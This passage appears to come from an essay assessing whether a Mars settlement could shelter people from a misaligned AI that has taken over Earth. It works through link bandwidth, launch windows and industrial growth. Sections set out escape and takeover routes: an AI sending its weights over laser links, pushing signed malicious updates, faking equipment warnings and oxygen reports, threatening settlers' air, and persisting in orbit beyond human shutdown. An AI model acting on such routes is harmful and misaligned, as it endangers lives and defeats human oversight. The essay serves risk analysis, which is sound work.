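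The other way to get settlements before superintelligence is to slow AI down. Garrett's paper ends by calling for strict global regulation, although he also says that regulating AI will be "very difficult, if not impossible". On Musk's figures, the delay would have to last at least 15 years for a Mars city to exist in time. A city that could survive without Earth would need a much longer delay.

### How many people a self-sufficient city needs

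Musk has often said that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million people. In a 2016 talk, he estimated that reaching that point would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship. If the first ship lands in 2031 or 2032, the city would become self-sufficient between about 2071 and 2132. This timeline is close to Garrett's "many decades" and much slower than building a city in twenty years.

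Other published estimates are far lower. In 2020 the French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in *Scientific Reports* that 110 people would be enough. In 2023 researchers at George Mason University put the figure at 22. The three estimates differ by a factor of up to 45,000, mainly because they are answers to different questions.

Salotti compared the hours of work that settlers would need to survive with the hours they would have. Settlers would have to produce air, food, shelter and tools, but a larger group could divide the work on anything its members share, such as a greenhouse. Salotti's model calculates the smallest group that would have enough time for all the necessary work. The answer depends heavily on how much people can share and how long each job takes on Mars, which nobody has measured.

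To study psychology, the George Mason researchers simulated a small mining colony whose members had different personality types and had to cope with accidents, stress and one another for up to 28 years. The smallest starting group that kept the colony going was 22 people. But the colony depended on supplies from Earth, which could arrive late. The figure of 22 is therefore for an outpost that Earth still supplies, and after an AI takeover those deliveries would stop for good.

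Salotti's estimate of 110 people comes closer to what a refuge needs, because it concerns people supporting themselves. But a group that small would have to live simply. It could not staff a chip factory along with the mines, refineries and machine shops that supply it, so it would have to manage without new computers once the old ones failed. Musk's figure of one million is a guess at how many people a whole industrial economy requires, and he has not derived it from a detailed model.

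Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, explains why industry is the main difficulty in making space settlements independent. Isaac Newton could not have built a smartphone even with complete instructions, because nobody in his time could make the parts or the machines that make the parts. Metzger, a planetary scientist at the University of Central Florida, warns that simply putting colonies on Mars would leave them dependent on Earth. He wants robots to build a self-replicating industry in space first.

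The number of settlers needed therefore depends on how much work machines do. Metzger calculates that machines in the United States already do more than a thousand times as much physical work as the country's workers could do with their muscles. With good enough robots, a few thousand settlers might do what Musk expects of a million.

This solution has a drawback for a refuge from AI, because robots that can keep a city going without Earth could also keep an AI going without Earth, or without people. Ivliev's threshold for machines that can spread through space is an industry that repairs and extends itself away from its home planet, and a small city needs nearly the same thing to be independent. The settlers could avoid this problem by doing more of the work themselves, but then they would need far more people and time.

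### Putting the dangerous laboratory off Earth

Another option is to move the AI away from people. Garrett suggests that outposts in space could serve as test beds for advanced AI, where researchers could study it without immediately risking everyone on Earth. Metzger made a similar proposal in 2016, to build the computers at a safe distance and do the risky research there, though he called this "not a complete solution".

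Distance would protect Earth from an AI in a laboratory on Mars better than it would protect a refuge on Mars from an AI on Earth, so doubts about the refuge do not apply equally to the laboratory. An AI that had taken over Earth would have a whole planet's industry and years to prepare. An AI in a remote laboratory would start with only what its makers had given it, while people still controlled the receivers, the launch sites and the power supply.

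The weak point of such a laboratory is the data link, which researchers need to get results back to Earth. A slow link would make it hard for the AI to copy itself out. If the AI took up a terabyte, sending a full copy would take about three months at a million bits per second, and more than 250 years at a thousand. But even the slower link could carry a 15,000-word document in about a quarter of an hour. The document might be a design for a better chip or a recipe for a drug, with a flaw that nobody on Earth could recognise, or it might be a persuasive argument for a faster link.

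The researchers could limit the AI to answering yes or no, or accept only results they could check independently, such as mathematical proofs. This would make them much safer, but they would learn much less. They could also impose the same rules on a computer in a locked building on Earth. Distance adds physical protection, because nobody can walk out with a copy of the AI and a robot that escapes has nowhere to go.

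Even this advantage depends on what surrounds the laboratory. Metzger would have his robotic industry build the computers. He says the industry is no threat by itself, because it needs only the sort of automation that factories already use. A superintelligence nearby would make it a threat, since the superintelligence would have mines, factories and spacecraft within reach and few people around to stop it. It would have much less to work with on an otherwise empty Moon, with a power supply that the operators on Earth could cut.

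Commercial plans go in the opposite direction. Metzger himself would like to move most of the world's computing into space to save energy on Earth, with links far faster than today's internet. In June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite for running AI in orbit, about 600 kilometres up. According to Ivliev, the company wants permission for as many as a million of them. These computers would be in constant contact with Earth because customers would be using them.

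An isolated laboratory would also come late. Metzger expects his space industry to need two to four decades of steady investment to become self-sufficient, and AI companies don't seem likely to wait. A company that moved its most dangerous work to the Moon would pay more and progress more slowly than its rivals. Unless governments made all AI companies move such work, the first superintelligence would probably come from a laboratory on Earth.

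## A Mars city built by robots and linked to Earth

SpaceX wants robots to start building settlements on the Moon and Mars before any people arrive. AI would direct the robots, and settlers would move into buildings made by machines from Earth and run by software from Earth. If a misaligned AI took over Earth, it might be able to take over the city too without launching anything.

### SpaceX's plan

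SpaceX, which hopes to build a city on Mars, acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, on 2 February 2026 and now also makes Grok, a rival to ChatGPT. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors that it filed with the American stock-market regulator in June, describes in detail how the two businesses fit together. The company argues that people on a single planet face threats they can neither predict nor control, and that settling other planets would give humanity "species-level redundancy". It expects a base on the Moon to be a stepping stone to Mars.

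In this argument, AI is a way to speed up the work. It also gets most of SpaceX's capital spending, with $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, against about $1 billion for the space business. The company expects to start launching solar-powered computing satellites as early as 2028 and suggests there might eventually be millions. Its Starlink satellites, which already provide internet access in 164 countries and territories, would connect them to the ground.

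The satellites could also direct robots. Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, told the New York Post that nobody would put a very capable AI inside every robot. "You're going to have centralized compute", he said, and "the robots build the settlement before the humans show up" (Zimmerman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*). Cantrell no longer works for SpaceX, but Zimmerman reports that Musk himself plans to send robots ahead of people. In July SpaceX asked American regulators to approve 100,000 satellites, partly to supply computing power to AI devices on Earth and on the Moon.

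The robots would presumably be Optimus humanoids, which Musk's car company Tesla is developing. Grok operates inside them, according to Kingston (2026), an essay on Musk's growing power. If Grok also ran the robots on Mars, the same family of AI models might run the satellites, the robots and the settlers' computers, and a dangerous flaw in one of these systems would probably be in all of them.

Very little of this exists yet. SpaceX lists transport to Mars and manufacturing there among the industries that "do not exist today", and Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) contrasts such warnings with Musk's more confident public statements. Companies have a legal reason to disclose every possible risk, so the warnings don't show that SpaceX expects to fail. Starship has improved since then. Kennedy (2026) reports in *Is Starmind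 Realistic?* that it reached orbit on 28 September and released 26 satellites, and that in November the launch tower caught a ship returning from orbit.

NASA's scientific advisers also expect people on Mars to work with a lot of AI. An appendix to the National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) describes how AI agents could act as a virtual support team, helping astronauts with complex tasks. The agents might monitor the crew's health, track supplies and predict equipment failures. Chips are becoming small and efficient enough to run large language models on site, without a connection to Earth.

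The appendix also describes how humanoid robots might be trained. Astronauts would show the robots what to do on Mars. Engineers on Earth would then develop the models, using artificial training data, and upload them to the robots, which could keep working after the crew went home. This is a sensible training method, and it means that robots on Mars would routinely receive and run new software from Earth.

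The National Academies had in mind a small expedition whose crew could do many jobs by hand and leave if the machines became unreliable. The inhabitants of a city could not leave, and if robots had built the city before they arrived, none of them would have seen the pipes being installed.

### How far away Mars is for a signal

Radio and laser signals both travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The delay is therefore the distance divided by that speed:

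t = d / c

A signal between Earth and Mars takes 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. Earth's distance from the Sun varies between about 147 and 152 million kilometres, and Mars's between about 207 and 249 million. The planets can be as close as about 55 million kilometres (207 − 152) when they are on the same side of the Sun, and as far apart as 401 million kilometres (249 + 152) when they are on opposite sides.

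Sending a question and getting an answer takes twice as long. A robot on the Moon could ask a computer near Earth what to do and hear back in under three seconds, but a robot on Mars would wait between 6 and 45 minutes, which is too long if it is holding a heavy window that has begun to slip. SpaceX could not run a Martian building site from satellites around Earth, so it would need powerful computers on Mars or in orbit around it. The distance that Musk hopes will keep dangers away therefore gives SpaceX a reason to put capable AI near the settlers.

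The delay would also stop an AI on Earth from fighting the settlers in real time. The AI would have to send instructions in advance and leave the rest to software on Mars, much as engineers now do with a rover. This would be a serious handicap if the software there were simple. But if the city's computers could run a capable AI, the AI on Earth could send a copy of itself, which could respond to the settlers without the delay.

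### Sending an AI to Mars

SpaceX expects its next models to approach several trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send a terabyte to Mars depends on the link.

The fastest links over such distances so far come from a NASA experiment on Psyche, a spacecraft that left for an asteroid in October 2023. It sent data to Earth by laser:

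| Distance from Earth | Fastest rate (megabits per second) | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 31 million km (December 2023) | 267 | 8.3 hours |
| 226 million km (April 2024) | 25 | 3.7 days |
| 390 million km (June 2024) | 8.3 | 11 days |

The top rate, 267 megabits per second, was reached at a shorter distance than Mars's closest approach to Earth, which is about 55 million kilometres. It may still be a fair figure for Mars at its nearest. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts the light that arrives to a quarter. This rule correctly predicts the drop from 25 to 8.3 megabits per second between the last two rows. Calculated from the 25 megabit rate, the rate at 55 million kilometres would be more than 400. The equipment could not send faster than 267, so the actual rate would probably be 267, and the terabyte would take about 8 hours.

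All these rates are for data sent to Earth, but an AI on Earth would need to send data the other way. Psyche had a 4-watt laser and a telescope 22 centimetres wide, and the experiment worked because the telescope that caught the light, at Palomar in California, was 5 metres wide. NASA also shone a much more powerful laser from Earth at Psyche, mainly to help it aim, but this beam carried only about 2,000 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take more than a century to send.

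A city would have a better link than this. In 2024 SpaceX proposed a Mars relay network called Marslink, with a target of at least 4 megabits per second when Mars is at a middling distance from Earth. That is slower than Psyche's laser, and a terabyte would take 23 days to send. But 4 megabits per second was a minimum for scientific missions, and thousands of settlers would need far more.

Larger telescopes and a stronger laser would make the link faster, because the data rate is proportional to the laser's power and to the area of the telescope at each end. A 400-watt laser with a one-metre telescope in orbit around Earth could send data to another one-metre telescope in orbit around Mars. The laser would be 100 times as powerful as Psyche's and the sending telescope would have about 20 times the area, while the receiving telescope would have a twenty-fifth of the area of the one at Palomar.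 The rate would therefore be about 80 times as high, or 2 gigabits per second at 226 million kilometres, if the electronics could handle it. A terabyte would then arrive in a little over an hour. Nobody has built such a link, but it would be a much smaller project than building a city.

The link's speed therefore gives the settlers at most days or weeks to respond, and only if they notice that someone is sending them an AI. A file that size would stand out on a 4-megabit link but would be routine on a 2-gigabit link, where it might look like a month's films or a new model for the robots.

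### Ways into the city

The AI might not have to send a whole copy of itself, because a city that ran on Grok or another model from Earth would already have a very capable AI. If that same model had taken over Earth, its copies on Mars would probably have the same goals and might need only a short message telling them to act. Even at the 2,000 bits per second of NASA's laser beam to Psyche, a thousand bytes would take only about four seconds to send. The copies might not even need the message, since they could learn of the takeover from the settlers' own news and act then.

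If the city used a different model, the AI could change it through an update. Computers normally check that an update carries the digital signature of the company that made it. This check can't detect whether the company has lost control of its own systems, so an AI that controlled SpaceX's computers could sign any update. The settlers would think they were installing a better walking routine for the robots.

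The AI could also break into the Martian network, as the misaligned agents cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* have tried to do with systems on Earth. Unusually few people would be there to defend the network, and they would get most of their security software from Earth.

Once the AI was inside, the obvious target would be the air. If it shut off the machines that clean the air, carbon dioxide in a sealed habitat with 100 cubic metres of air per person would take about five days to reach 3%, a level that causes headaches and breathlessness. That would give settlers who understood their equipment considerable time to respond. An AI that also controlled the robots could do much more harm by opening the airlocks or breaking a wall.

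The AI systems that the National Academies describe would be more useful for deception. One that predicts failures could withhold a warning about a worn pump, and one that tracks supplies could report oxygen that wasn't there. If people died, the other settlers might blame bad luck or poor workmanship for some time. The AI wouldn't need to kill anyone if threatening to cut off their air made the settlers obey.

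Persuasion might be even easier. On 19 October 2026 Musk predicted that "super persuasive super intelligences" might "one-shot" people, and added, "I might be one of them." EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) notes that he didn't define the term or explicitly say that he meant AI. He presumably meant that they could win someone over in a single exchange. His prediction isn't evidence that such an AI is possible.

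An AI in control of Earth would have advantages besides eloquence, however. It would control all the news that reached Mars, and it could imitate the settlers' relatives and offer the settlers things they needed. Settlers running short of chips would find it hard to refuse a shipment from what claimed to be a new and friendly government on Earth, especially if refusing meant people would die. The AI would need to convince only the few people who could open the network.

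The communication delay would give the settlers some protection here, because it rules out live conversation with Earth and leaves them time to discuss each message among themselves. They would lose this protection if the AI already had a copy of itself in the city that could talk to them in private.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to switch off the receivers, which takes only a moment and would block every later message from Earth, but the settlers would have to know when to do it. A competent AI would hide its takeover and might keep sending good news and routine updates for months afterwards. The settlers could instead limit the link to a narrow plain-text channel from the beginning. This would block most attacks on the computers, although an attacker could still use text to persuade people or instruct an AI that reads it.

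A young city would lose a lot by cutting its link to Earth. Its engineers would lose access to new designs, and its doctors to specialists. The city could keep a large library, but the people who best understood its machines would be on Earth. Cutting the link also wouldn't remove hostile software that was already installed or stop a spacecraft from arriving.

As a milder version of the same defence, the city could keep talking to Earth but refuse to install new software. The reviews that Musk wants rival laboratories to carry out would take only a week or two, according to *Elon Musk on AI*. A city on Mars could wait much longer and accept only software that people on Earth had used safely for, say, five years. This would protect it from an AI that tampered with an update shortly before seizing power, but not from one that hid its intentions for more than five years.

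Old software would also be a particular problem on Mars. The National Academies warn that machine-learning systems may face conditions there for which their makers had no real or artificial training data. A system that worked well on Earth may then have to return to an earlier stage of testing. Settlers who had frozen their software would have to fix such failures themselves or stop using the system. Security flaws would also accumulate, and an attacker on Earth could study an identical copy of the software for years.

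The air supply doesn't have to depend on AI. Pressure valves, thermostats and simple controllers could run most of it, with people to watch them and hand pumps for emergencies. The International Space Station has kept crews alive since 2000 with conventional software and a great deal of maintenance. Engineers can test a simple controller thoroughly and write its program permanently into the chip, so no message from Earth could change it.

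This seems the most worthwhile of the defences, at least for life support. Its main drawback is the extra labour it requires. Metzger's robots might let a few thousand settlers do the work of a million, and a city that used only simple machines would give up most of that gain. It could compromise by keeping clever robots outside, in the mines and on the building sites, and using simple machines inside. But the robots outside would still be strong enough to break in, so each would need an off switch that a person could reach and software could not override.

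The last option is to have a separate AI guard the city. If Grok ran the robots, a model from another company might check its updates and watch for strange behaviour. This would help against a flaw that only Grok had. Otherwise, the city would rely heavily on Grok's maker, xAI. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi writes that xAI's former safety team has left, and reports Musk's answer that everyone at the company was responsible for safety.

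An AI from another laboratory on Earth would not be very independent, though. Its makers would probably have trained it on much of the same text, using similar methods and chips from the same factories. An AI that had taken over Earth would also control that laboratory. The settlers could avoid this problem by training a model on Mars, but SpaceX's two largest computing centres use about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A city that could spare so much power would already be very advanced. The settlers could train smaller models for particular jobs much sooner.

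All of these defences eventually depend on the supply of chips. Electrek (2026) reports that Musk's companies have planned a chip factory called Terafab, which would make one kind of chip for Tesla's robots and cars and another for SpaceX's computing satellites. SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework, with no firm projects or dates. Even if it is built, the factory would be on Earth, so a Mars city would have to import the chips for its robots. Whoever designed those chips could hide a weakness that no software check would find. After a takeover, the shipments would stop or the AI would control what was in them.

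For the same reason, the city would be in trouble even if the AI ignored it. Its robots would fail one by one, and the settlers could not replace them.

Rough numbers show how much this lowers *s*, the chance that Mars survives once Earth has fallen. Suppose there were a 20% chance that the settlers cut their links in time and had no hostile software in the city, and a 10% chance that the city could then live without Earth. It would survive in 2% of takeovers, and the chance of losing both planets would fall from 10% to 9.8%. The 20% and 10% chances of success are guesses. The first might be much higher for a city that had used simple life support from the start, and the second would rise over the decades as the city built up its industry. But SpaceX's published plan, with AI in the robots and factories on Earth, gives little reason to raise either. And 2% is too high if the AI would follow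 its signals with spacecraft.

### An industrial base for the AI

Building a linked city might put people in more danger, because it would require robots, factories and computers beyond Earth that a misaligned AI could use. People on Earth can turn off a data centre by cutting its power, but they would find it much harder to turn off a million satellites with their own solar panels or a factory on the Moon that repairs itself.

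SpaceX's plans come close to this. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reproduces the company's merger announcement, which describes lunar factories that would make satellites from local materials. An electromagnetic launcher would send 500 to 1,000 terawatts' worth of AI satellites into deep space every year. The world now uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so one year's launches would have well over a hundred times that power. The Space Review's *Musk’s Moon mania* reports that Musk calls the lunar site "Moonbase Alpha" and wants a "self-growing" city there.

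Kingston makes a political version of this objection, arguing that most states could neither reach computers in orbit nor cut off their energy, and so could not control Musk, his satellites or his AI. A few governments have weapons that can destroy satellites, but Kingston doubts that even superpowers could keep up if the machines' power grew exponentially. The worry is partly about Musk himself, but it applies more strongly to an AI that no longer obeyed him.

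Musk seems to accept that this will happen eventually. In August 2026 he told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had acquired, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX should therefore build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that it hardly matters who builds an uncontrollable AI first. It could matter if the builder's choices affected the AI's goals, but Musk didn't make that argument in Landymore's account.

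In October Musk went further and said that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he still warns about the risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). He has long used the phrase "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* cites a 2014 post in which he hoped that humans were not just the bootloader for a digital superintelligence.

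These remarks give the off-world industry a purpose beyond protecting people. Someone who wanted only to protect people from AI would keep advanced AI away from the settlement, but someone who also wanted superintelligence to reach the stars would build much the same satellites and lunar factories that critics fear. Musk may believe that he can protect people and spread superintelligence if the superintelligence likes people. In that case, the settlement would be safe because the AI was friendly, and a friendly AI would also have left the people on Earth alone.

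The best of several good replies to the objection is that satellites in low orbit depend on supplies from Earth. They last only about five years, can't build or repair anything, and use chips made on Earth. An AI confined to them could think and send messages, but it would lose computing power as its hardware failed. A constellation also uses fuel to avoid collisions, and in 2025 Starlink satellites made more than 1,000 manoeuvres a day for this purpose. People who had regained control of the ground could refuse to launch replacements, block the AI's signals and wait for the satellites to fail.

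Waiting would be unpleasant, because the satellites could still reach any connected machine on Earth in the meantime. It would also fail if a lunar industry could make its own satellites. Chips would probably be the last part such an industry learned to make, so governments could keep the AI dependent on Earth by insisting that chip factories stay there until people had good reason to trust it. But the same rule would keep Mars settlers dependent on Earth, and a city that couldn't make its own chips could not be a refuge.

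Another reply is that an AI strong enough to take over Earth wouldn't need a base in space. This is true of a superintelligence that wins easily, but a base would matter most in a close contest. If people could otherwise stop an AI by shutting down every data centre on Earth, copies in orbit could survive and try again. Early misaligned AIs may well be this weak, so the objection is more serious than it first appears.

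The plans may also fail. SpaceX hopes to put 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit each year, which it calculates would require launching about a million tonnes. By March 2026 it had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total. If the orbital industry is never built, an AI can't shelter there, but the Mars city meant to shelter people might not be built either.

Finally, companies may build the satellites whether or not anyone goes to Mars, since they would sell the computing to customers on Earth. The city would then not be the cause of the extra risk. But when SpaceX announced the merger, it said that data centres in space would "fund and enable" self-growing bases on the Moon and a civilisation on Mars. If humanity gets its refuge this way, any assessment of the refuge should include the risk from the satellites.

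Even a small increase in that risk would outweigh the benefit. Suppose AI-run industry in space raised the chance of a takeover of Earth from 10% to 11%. The city would then have to survive more than 9% of takeovers to bring the chance of losing everything back to 10%. A linked city is estimated to survive 2% of them, so the chance would be 10.8%, slightly higher than the 10% without the project.

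## A Mars city that cuts its links: arrival by spacecraft

Suppose that the city on Mars can make everything it needs, including its own chips, and that it stopped accepting data and shipments from Earth before any hostile software got in. A misaligned AI that had taken over Earth could then no longer reach the settlers by radio. It would have to send a spacecraft across at least 55 million kilometres.

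These assumptions are generous, since such a city might need a million people and most of a century to build. But Musk's argument about distance should work best for this city, so if distance can't protect it, distance can't protect weaker settlements either.

### The cheapest route

A spacecraft bound for Mars spends nearly the whole trip coasting around the Sun. The path that needs the least propellant, called a Hohmann transfer, is half of an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and Mars's orbit at the other. Earth is 1 astronomical unit (AU) from the Sun, and Mars is on average 1.524 AU from the Sun. The ellipse is therefore 2.524 AU long, and half its length, the semi-major axis, is 1.262 AU.

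Kepler's third law turns this length into a time. If *a* is the semi-major axis in AU and *T* is the time for a full orbit in years:

T = a^1.5 = 1.262^1.5 ≈ 1.418 years

The ship flies only half the ellipse, which takes 0.709 years, or about 259 days.

Mars has to be at the far end when the ship gets there. In 259 days Mars moves about 136 degrees around the Sun, while the ship moves 180 degrees, so the ship must leave when Mars is about 44 degrees ahead of Earth. Earth goes round the Sun in 365.25 days and Mars in 687. The interval *S* between one such alignment and the next is given by:

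1/S = 1/365.25 − 1/687, so S ≈ 780 days

Launch windows to Mars open every 26 months. An AI that had just missed one would face the longest delay, about 32 months on Musk's six-month path or about 34 on the path that uses the least fuel. If the takeover came at a random time, the wait for a window would average 13 months, and the total delay on the six-month path would average about 19.

The AI might arrive sooner than this if it planned ahead. It could seize power a few weeks before a launch window opened, or launch its ships before the takeover and pass them off as an ordinary scientific mission. But if the takeover wrecked the launch sites, the 32 months would start only when the AI had a ship ready to fly.

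A spacecraft could reach a city on the Moon with almost no delay. Basenor reports that SpaceX could launch there every ten days and that the trip would take two days, so the longest wait plus transit would be 12 days.

### Leaving early and flying faster

A ship with enough propellant doesn't have to wait for a window. It can leave on any day, and the rocket equation gives the price:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / v_e)

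Here m₀ is the ship's mass with full tanks, m₁ is its mass with empty tanks, Δv is the total change in speed it needs, and v_e is its exhaust speed. Starship's engines burn methane, and their exhaust leaves at about 3.7 kilometres per second in space. Every extra 2.6 kilometres per second of Δv therefore doubles the fuelled mass for the same ship and cargo. A space agency would soon run out of money paying for this growth. But an AI in control of Earth would own every propellant plant and launch pad, and it wouldn't have to bring a crew home.

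Mission planners already consider trips to Mars outside the planetary alignments that require the least propellant. *Mission Opportunities for Human Exploration of Nearby Planetary Bodies* (2016) compares two kinds of round trip. The kind that uses less propellant takes about two and a half years, because the crew spends more than a year at Mars waiting for the planets to line up. With more propellant, a crew could leave Mars after about a month and be home within 1.6 years of setting out, usually by flying past Venus on the way there or back.

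Ships can also fly faster within a launch window. *3 months transit time to Mars for human missions using SpaceX Starship* (Kingdon, 2025) says spacecraft have usually taken six to nine months to reach Mars, and argues that halving this requires no new kind of engine. Universe Today's *Missions to Mars with the Starship Could Only Take Three Months* gives Kingdon's transit times as 90 days for a trip in 2033 and 104 days for one in 2035. Kingdon thinks Starship could make the trip in about three months in any launch window. Nobody knows how fast it could hit the Martian atmosphere and survive. That limit matters a great deal for passengers, but it wouldn't constrain an AI that intended the ship to crash.

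More exotic engines might be faster still. *Achieving the required mobility in the solar system through Direct Fusion Drive* (2020) calculates that a fusion-powered ship could carry 30 tonnes to Mars in 120 days, although nobody has built a fusion engine. *Design of a rapid transit to Mars mission using laser-thermal propulsion* (2022) proposes a 45-day trip. A 10-metre-wide array of lasers on the ground would heat the ship's propellant for about an hour as the ship left Earth. In the paper's example, a ship that left a month and a half after NASA's Perseverance rover did in 2020 would arrive three and a half months before it.

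A faster spacecraft would not shorten the longest delay much, because most of that delay is spent waiting for a launch window. A 45-day flight after a full 26-month wait still takes about 27 months in total. An AI in a hurry would save more time by using extra fuel to launch outside the window, and might then get something to Mars within a year. If it was not in a hurry, it would probably wait for the window and send a larger payload.

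### What the delay is worth

Basenor supports Musk's claim that distance lowers the risk by writing that a rogue AI would not "travel at the speed of a Starship". But an AI aboard a Starship would travel at that speed, and the ship could carry it much more easily than a virus, which needs a living host for the whole trip.

The value of a delay depends on what happens on Earth in the meantime. Imagine a plague so short-lived that it has an even chance of burning out in any six months. The chance that it is still going after 32 months is:

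(1/2)^(32/6) ≈ 2.5%

Musk is right about this plague, and distance is an excellent defence against it. But an AI regime with an even chance of collapsing in any 20-year period would have a 91% chance of still being there after 32 months, so the delay would achieve very little. If the regime's industry doubled every year, it would also be about six times as large when its first ship arrived as on the day of the takeover.

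An AI takeover could collapse on its own, for instance if the AI couldn't maintain the power stations and chip factories it ran on. But an AI that could keep Earth's industry running would benefit from the wait, unless the city benefited more.

The city would have up to three years to prepare. After switching off its receivers, it could still watch Earth through telescopes, and it might see the lights of cities go out or count the launches. The settlers could dig shelters, stockpile spare parts, move people out of the largest halls and build a few interceptors, but they could not build an industry to match Earth's. A city of a million people would start with about one eight-thousandth of Earth's population and, if output per person were the same, the same fraction of Earth's industry.

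The 32 months are also only the delay before the first attack, and the AI could send more ships in every later launch window. If the city had a 90% chance of surviving each time, it would have a 35% chance of lasting ten windows, or about 21 years, and a 4% chance of lasting thirty, or about 64 years. To survive indefinitely, it would have to keep improving its odds while the AI's factories might be multiplying.

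### Industry that copies itself

Factories multiply slowly today because they need human workers, who can't be manufactured. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers an economy in which robots do all the work, so factories can produce their own workforce. Using American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculates that such an economy would double about every year if it put all its output into expanding, or in somewhat under two years once he allows for the time it takes to build things. He assumes no new inventions, so a superintelligence might make it grow faster.

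Industry would grow more slowly at first, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second time. When the first launch window opened, the AI's industry would probably be not much bigger than today's. That would be easily enough to attack one city, but the slow start suggests that the city's prospects would be best in the first few years.

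An industry that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in ten years. Slower doubling changes the picture considerably:

| Doubling time | Growth in 32 months | Growth in 10 years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.3 times | 1,024 times | 10 years |
| 2 years | 2.5 times | 32 times | 20 years |
| 5 years | 1.4 times | 4 times | 50 years |

The difference between the top and bottom rows could be most of a lifetime for the people in the city. Slower growth would also give the AI longer to fail and the settlers longer to prepare or leave. The difference matters less for a refuge meant to last indefinitely, since even the slowest of these industries grows a thousandfold within a couple of generations.

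On Earth, growth would eventually run into limits on land, fuel and heat. It could go much further in space, which is the attraction of the self-replicating industry that Metzger wants robots to build. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models how this industry might begin on the Moon. A complete factory would be far too heavy to send, so the plan starts with a small set of excavators, refineries, 3D printers and robots. These make a second set that is worse than the first, because parts made from its crude alloys have to be two and a half times as heavy to be strong enough. Each later set is more capable. Earth supplies the chips at first, but by the sixth generation the lunar industry makes everything itself.

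The time each generation takes depends mainly on the machines' weight relative to their hourly output. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and makes about 4 kilograms of parts an hour, so it would take about 80 days of continuous work to produce its own weight, but Metzger and colleagues allow two years per generation. In their more modest case, 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the ambitious case, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 robots. If the industry then tripled every year, as they suppose, it would use more energy than the United States in 11 years and a million times as much 12 years after that.

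The model is simple, and some of its results change a lot with the inputs. If the machines had sunlight 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry would end up less than a tenth as large. With the 3D printers on sale when Metzger and colleagues did the work, each generation might have taken ten years instead of two. Their growth rate is therefore much more doubtful than their general claim that such an industry is possible.

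Metzger and colleagues also warn that the first nation to control such an industry would have "a perpetual lead in industrial power" over any nation that started later. A Mars city would have the same problem with Earth. If both doubled every year, the city would always be 8,000 times smaller. To catch up, it would need 13 more doublings than Earth, because 2¹³ is about 8,000. It could manage this if the AI had little interest in growth, but hardly if the AI was expanding as fast as it could.

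### Taking Mercury apart

The most extreme published example of this kind of growth is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy that a probe could still reach. To collect that much energy, they propose dismantling Mercury and turning it into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

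The calculation assumes that the work begins with one square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury, and that collectors turn a third of the sunlight that falls on them into useful power. A tenth of that power is used to throw material off the planet, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram. Half of the material is suitable for making more collectors, and it takes five years to make them and put them in the right orbit. On these assumptions, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the material is removed in the last four years.

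A rough calculation supports this result. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of panels yields about 3 billion watts, of which 300 million go into lifting material. That lifts about 34 kilograms a second, half of which is usable. The finished swarm has about 4 kilograms of reflector per square metre, so the panels lift enough for another square kilometre in about three days. Over a five-year cycle, the collecting area grows by a factor of nearly 700. About six such cycles turn one square kilometre into a swarm that surrounds the Sun.

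The project's length therefore depends mainly on the five-year processing time, which Armstrong and Sandberg chose without designing the factories. If processing took ten years, the project would take somewhat more than 50 years. They say the details hardly matter as long as each round of collectors can power the next. Full automation is the harder requirement. They expect humans to have self-replicating machines and AI at some point in "the next few millennia", which is too vague to be much use as a forecast. An AI that had taken over Earth might develop them much sooner, but nobody knows whether that would take years or centuries.

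Their estimates for the weight of a self-replicating machine are very uncertain. They use a figure of 30 grams, because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a detailed design for a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas published in 1980. Five Starships might carry that much. But the Freitas probe would take 500 years to make one copy, mainly because it would gather fuel so slowly, so it would pose little threat to a city on Mars.

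An AI could attack faster if it could land a seed factory on the far side of Mars. It could then build its machines there instead of carrying them from Earth, so launch windows would no longer matter and the city would lose most of the protection that distance provides.

A Dyson swarm could ruin the city even if the AI never attacked it. A complete swarm would block the sunlight that the city's solar panels and greenhouses need, although its waste heat would still reach Mars. The settlers could survive on nuclear power if they had prepared for it, but they would have to endure the side effects of the AI's projects for as long as those projects continued.

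### Breaking a city on Mars

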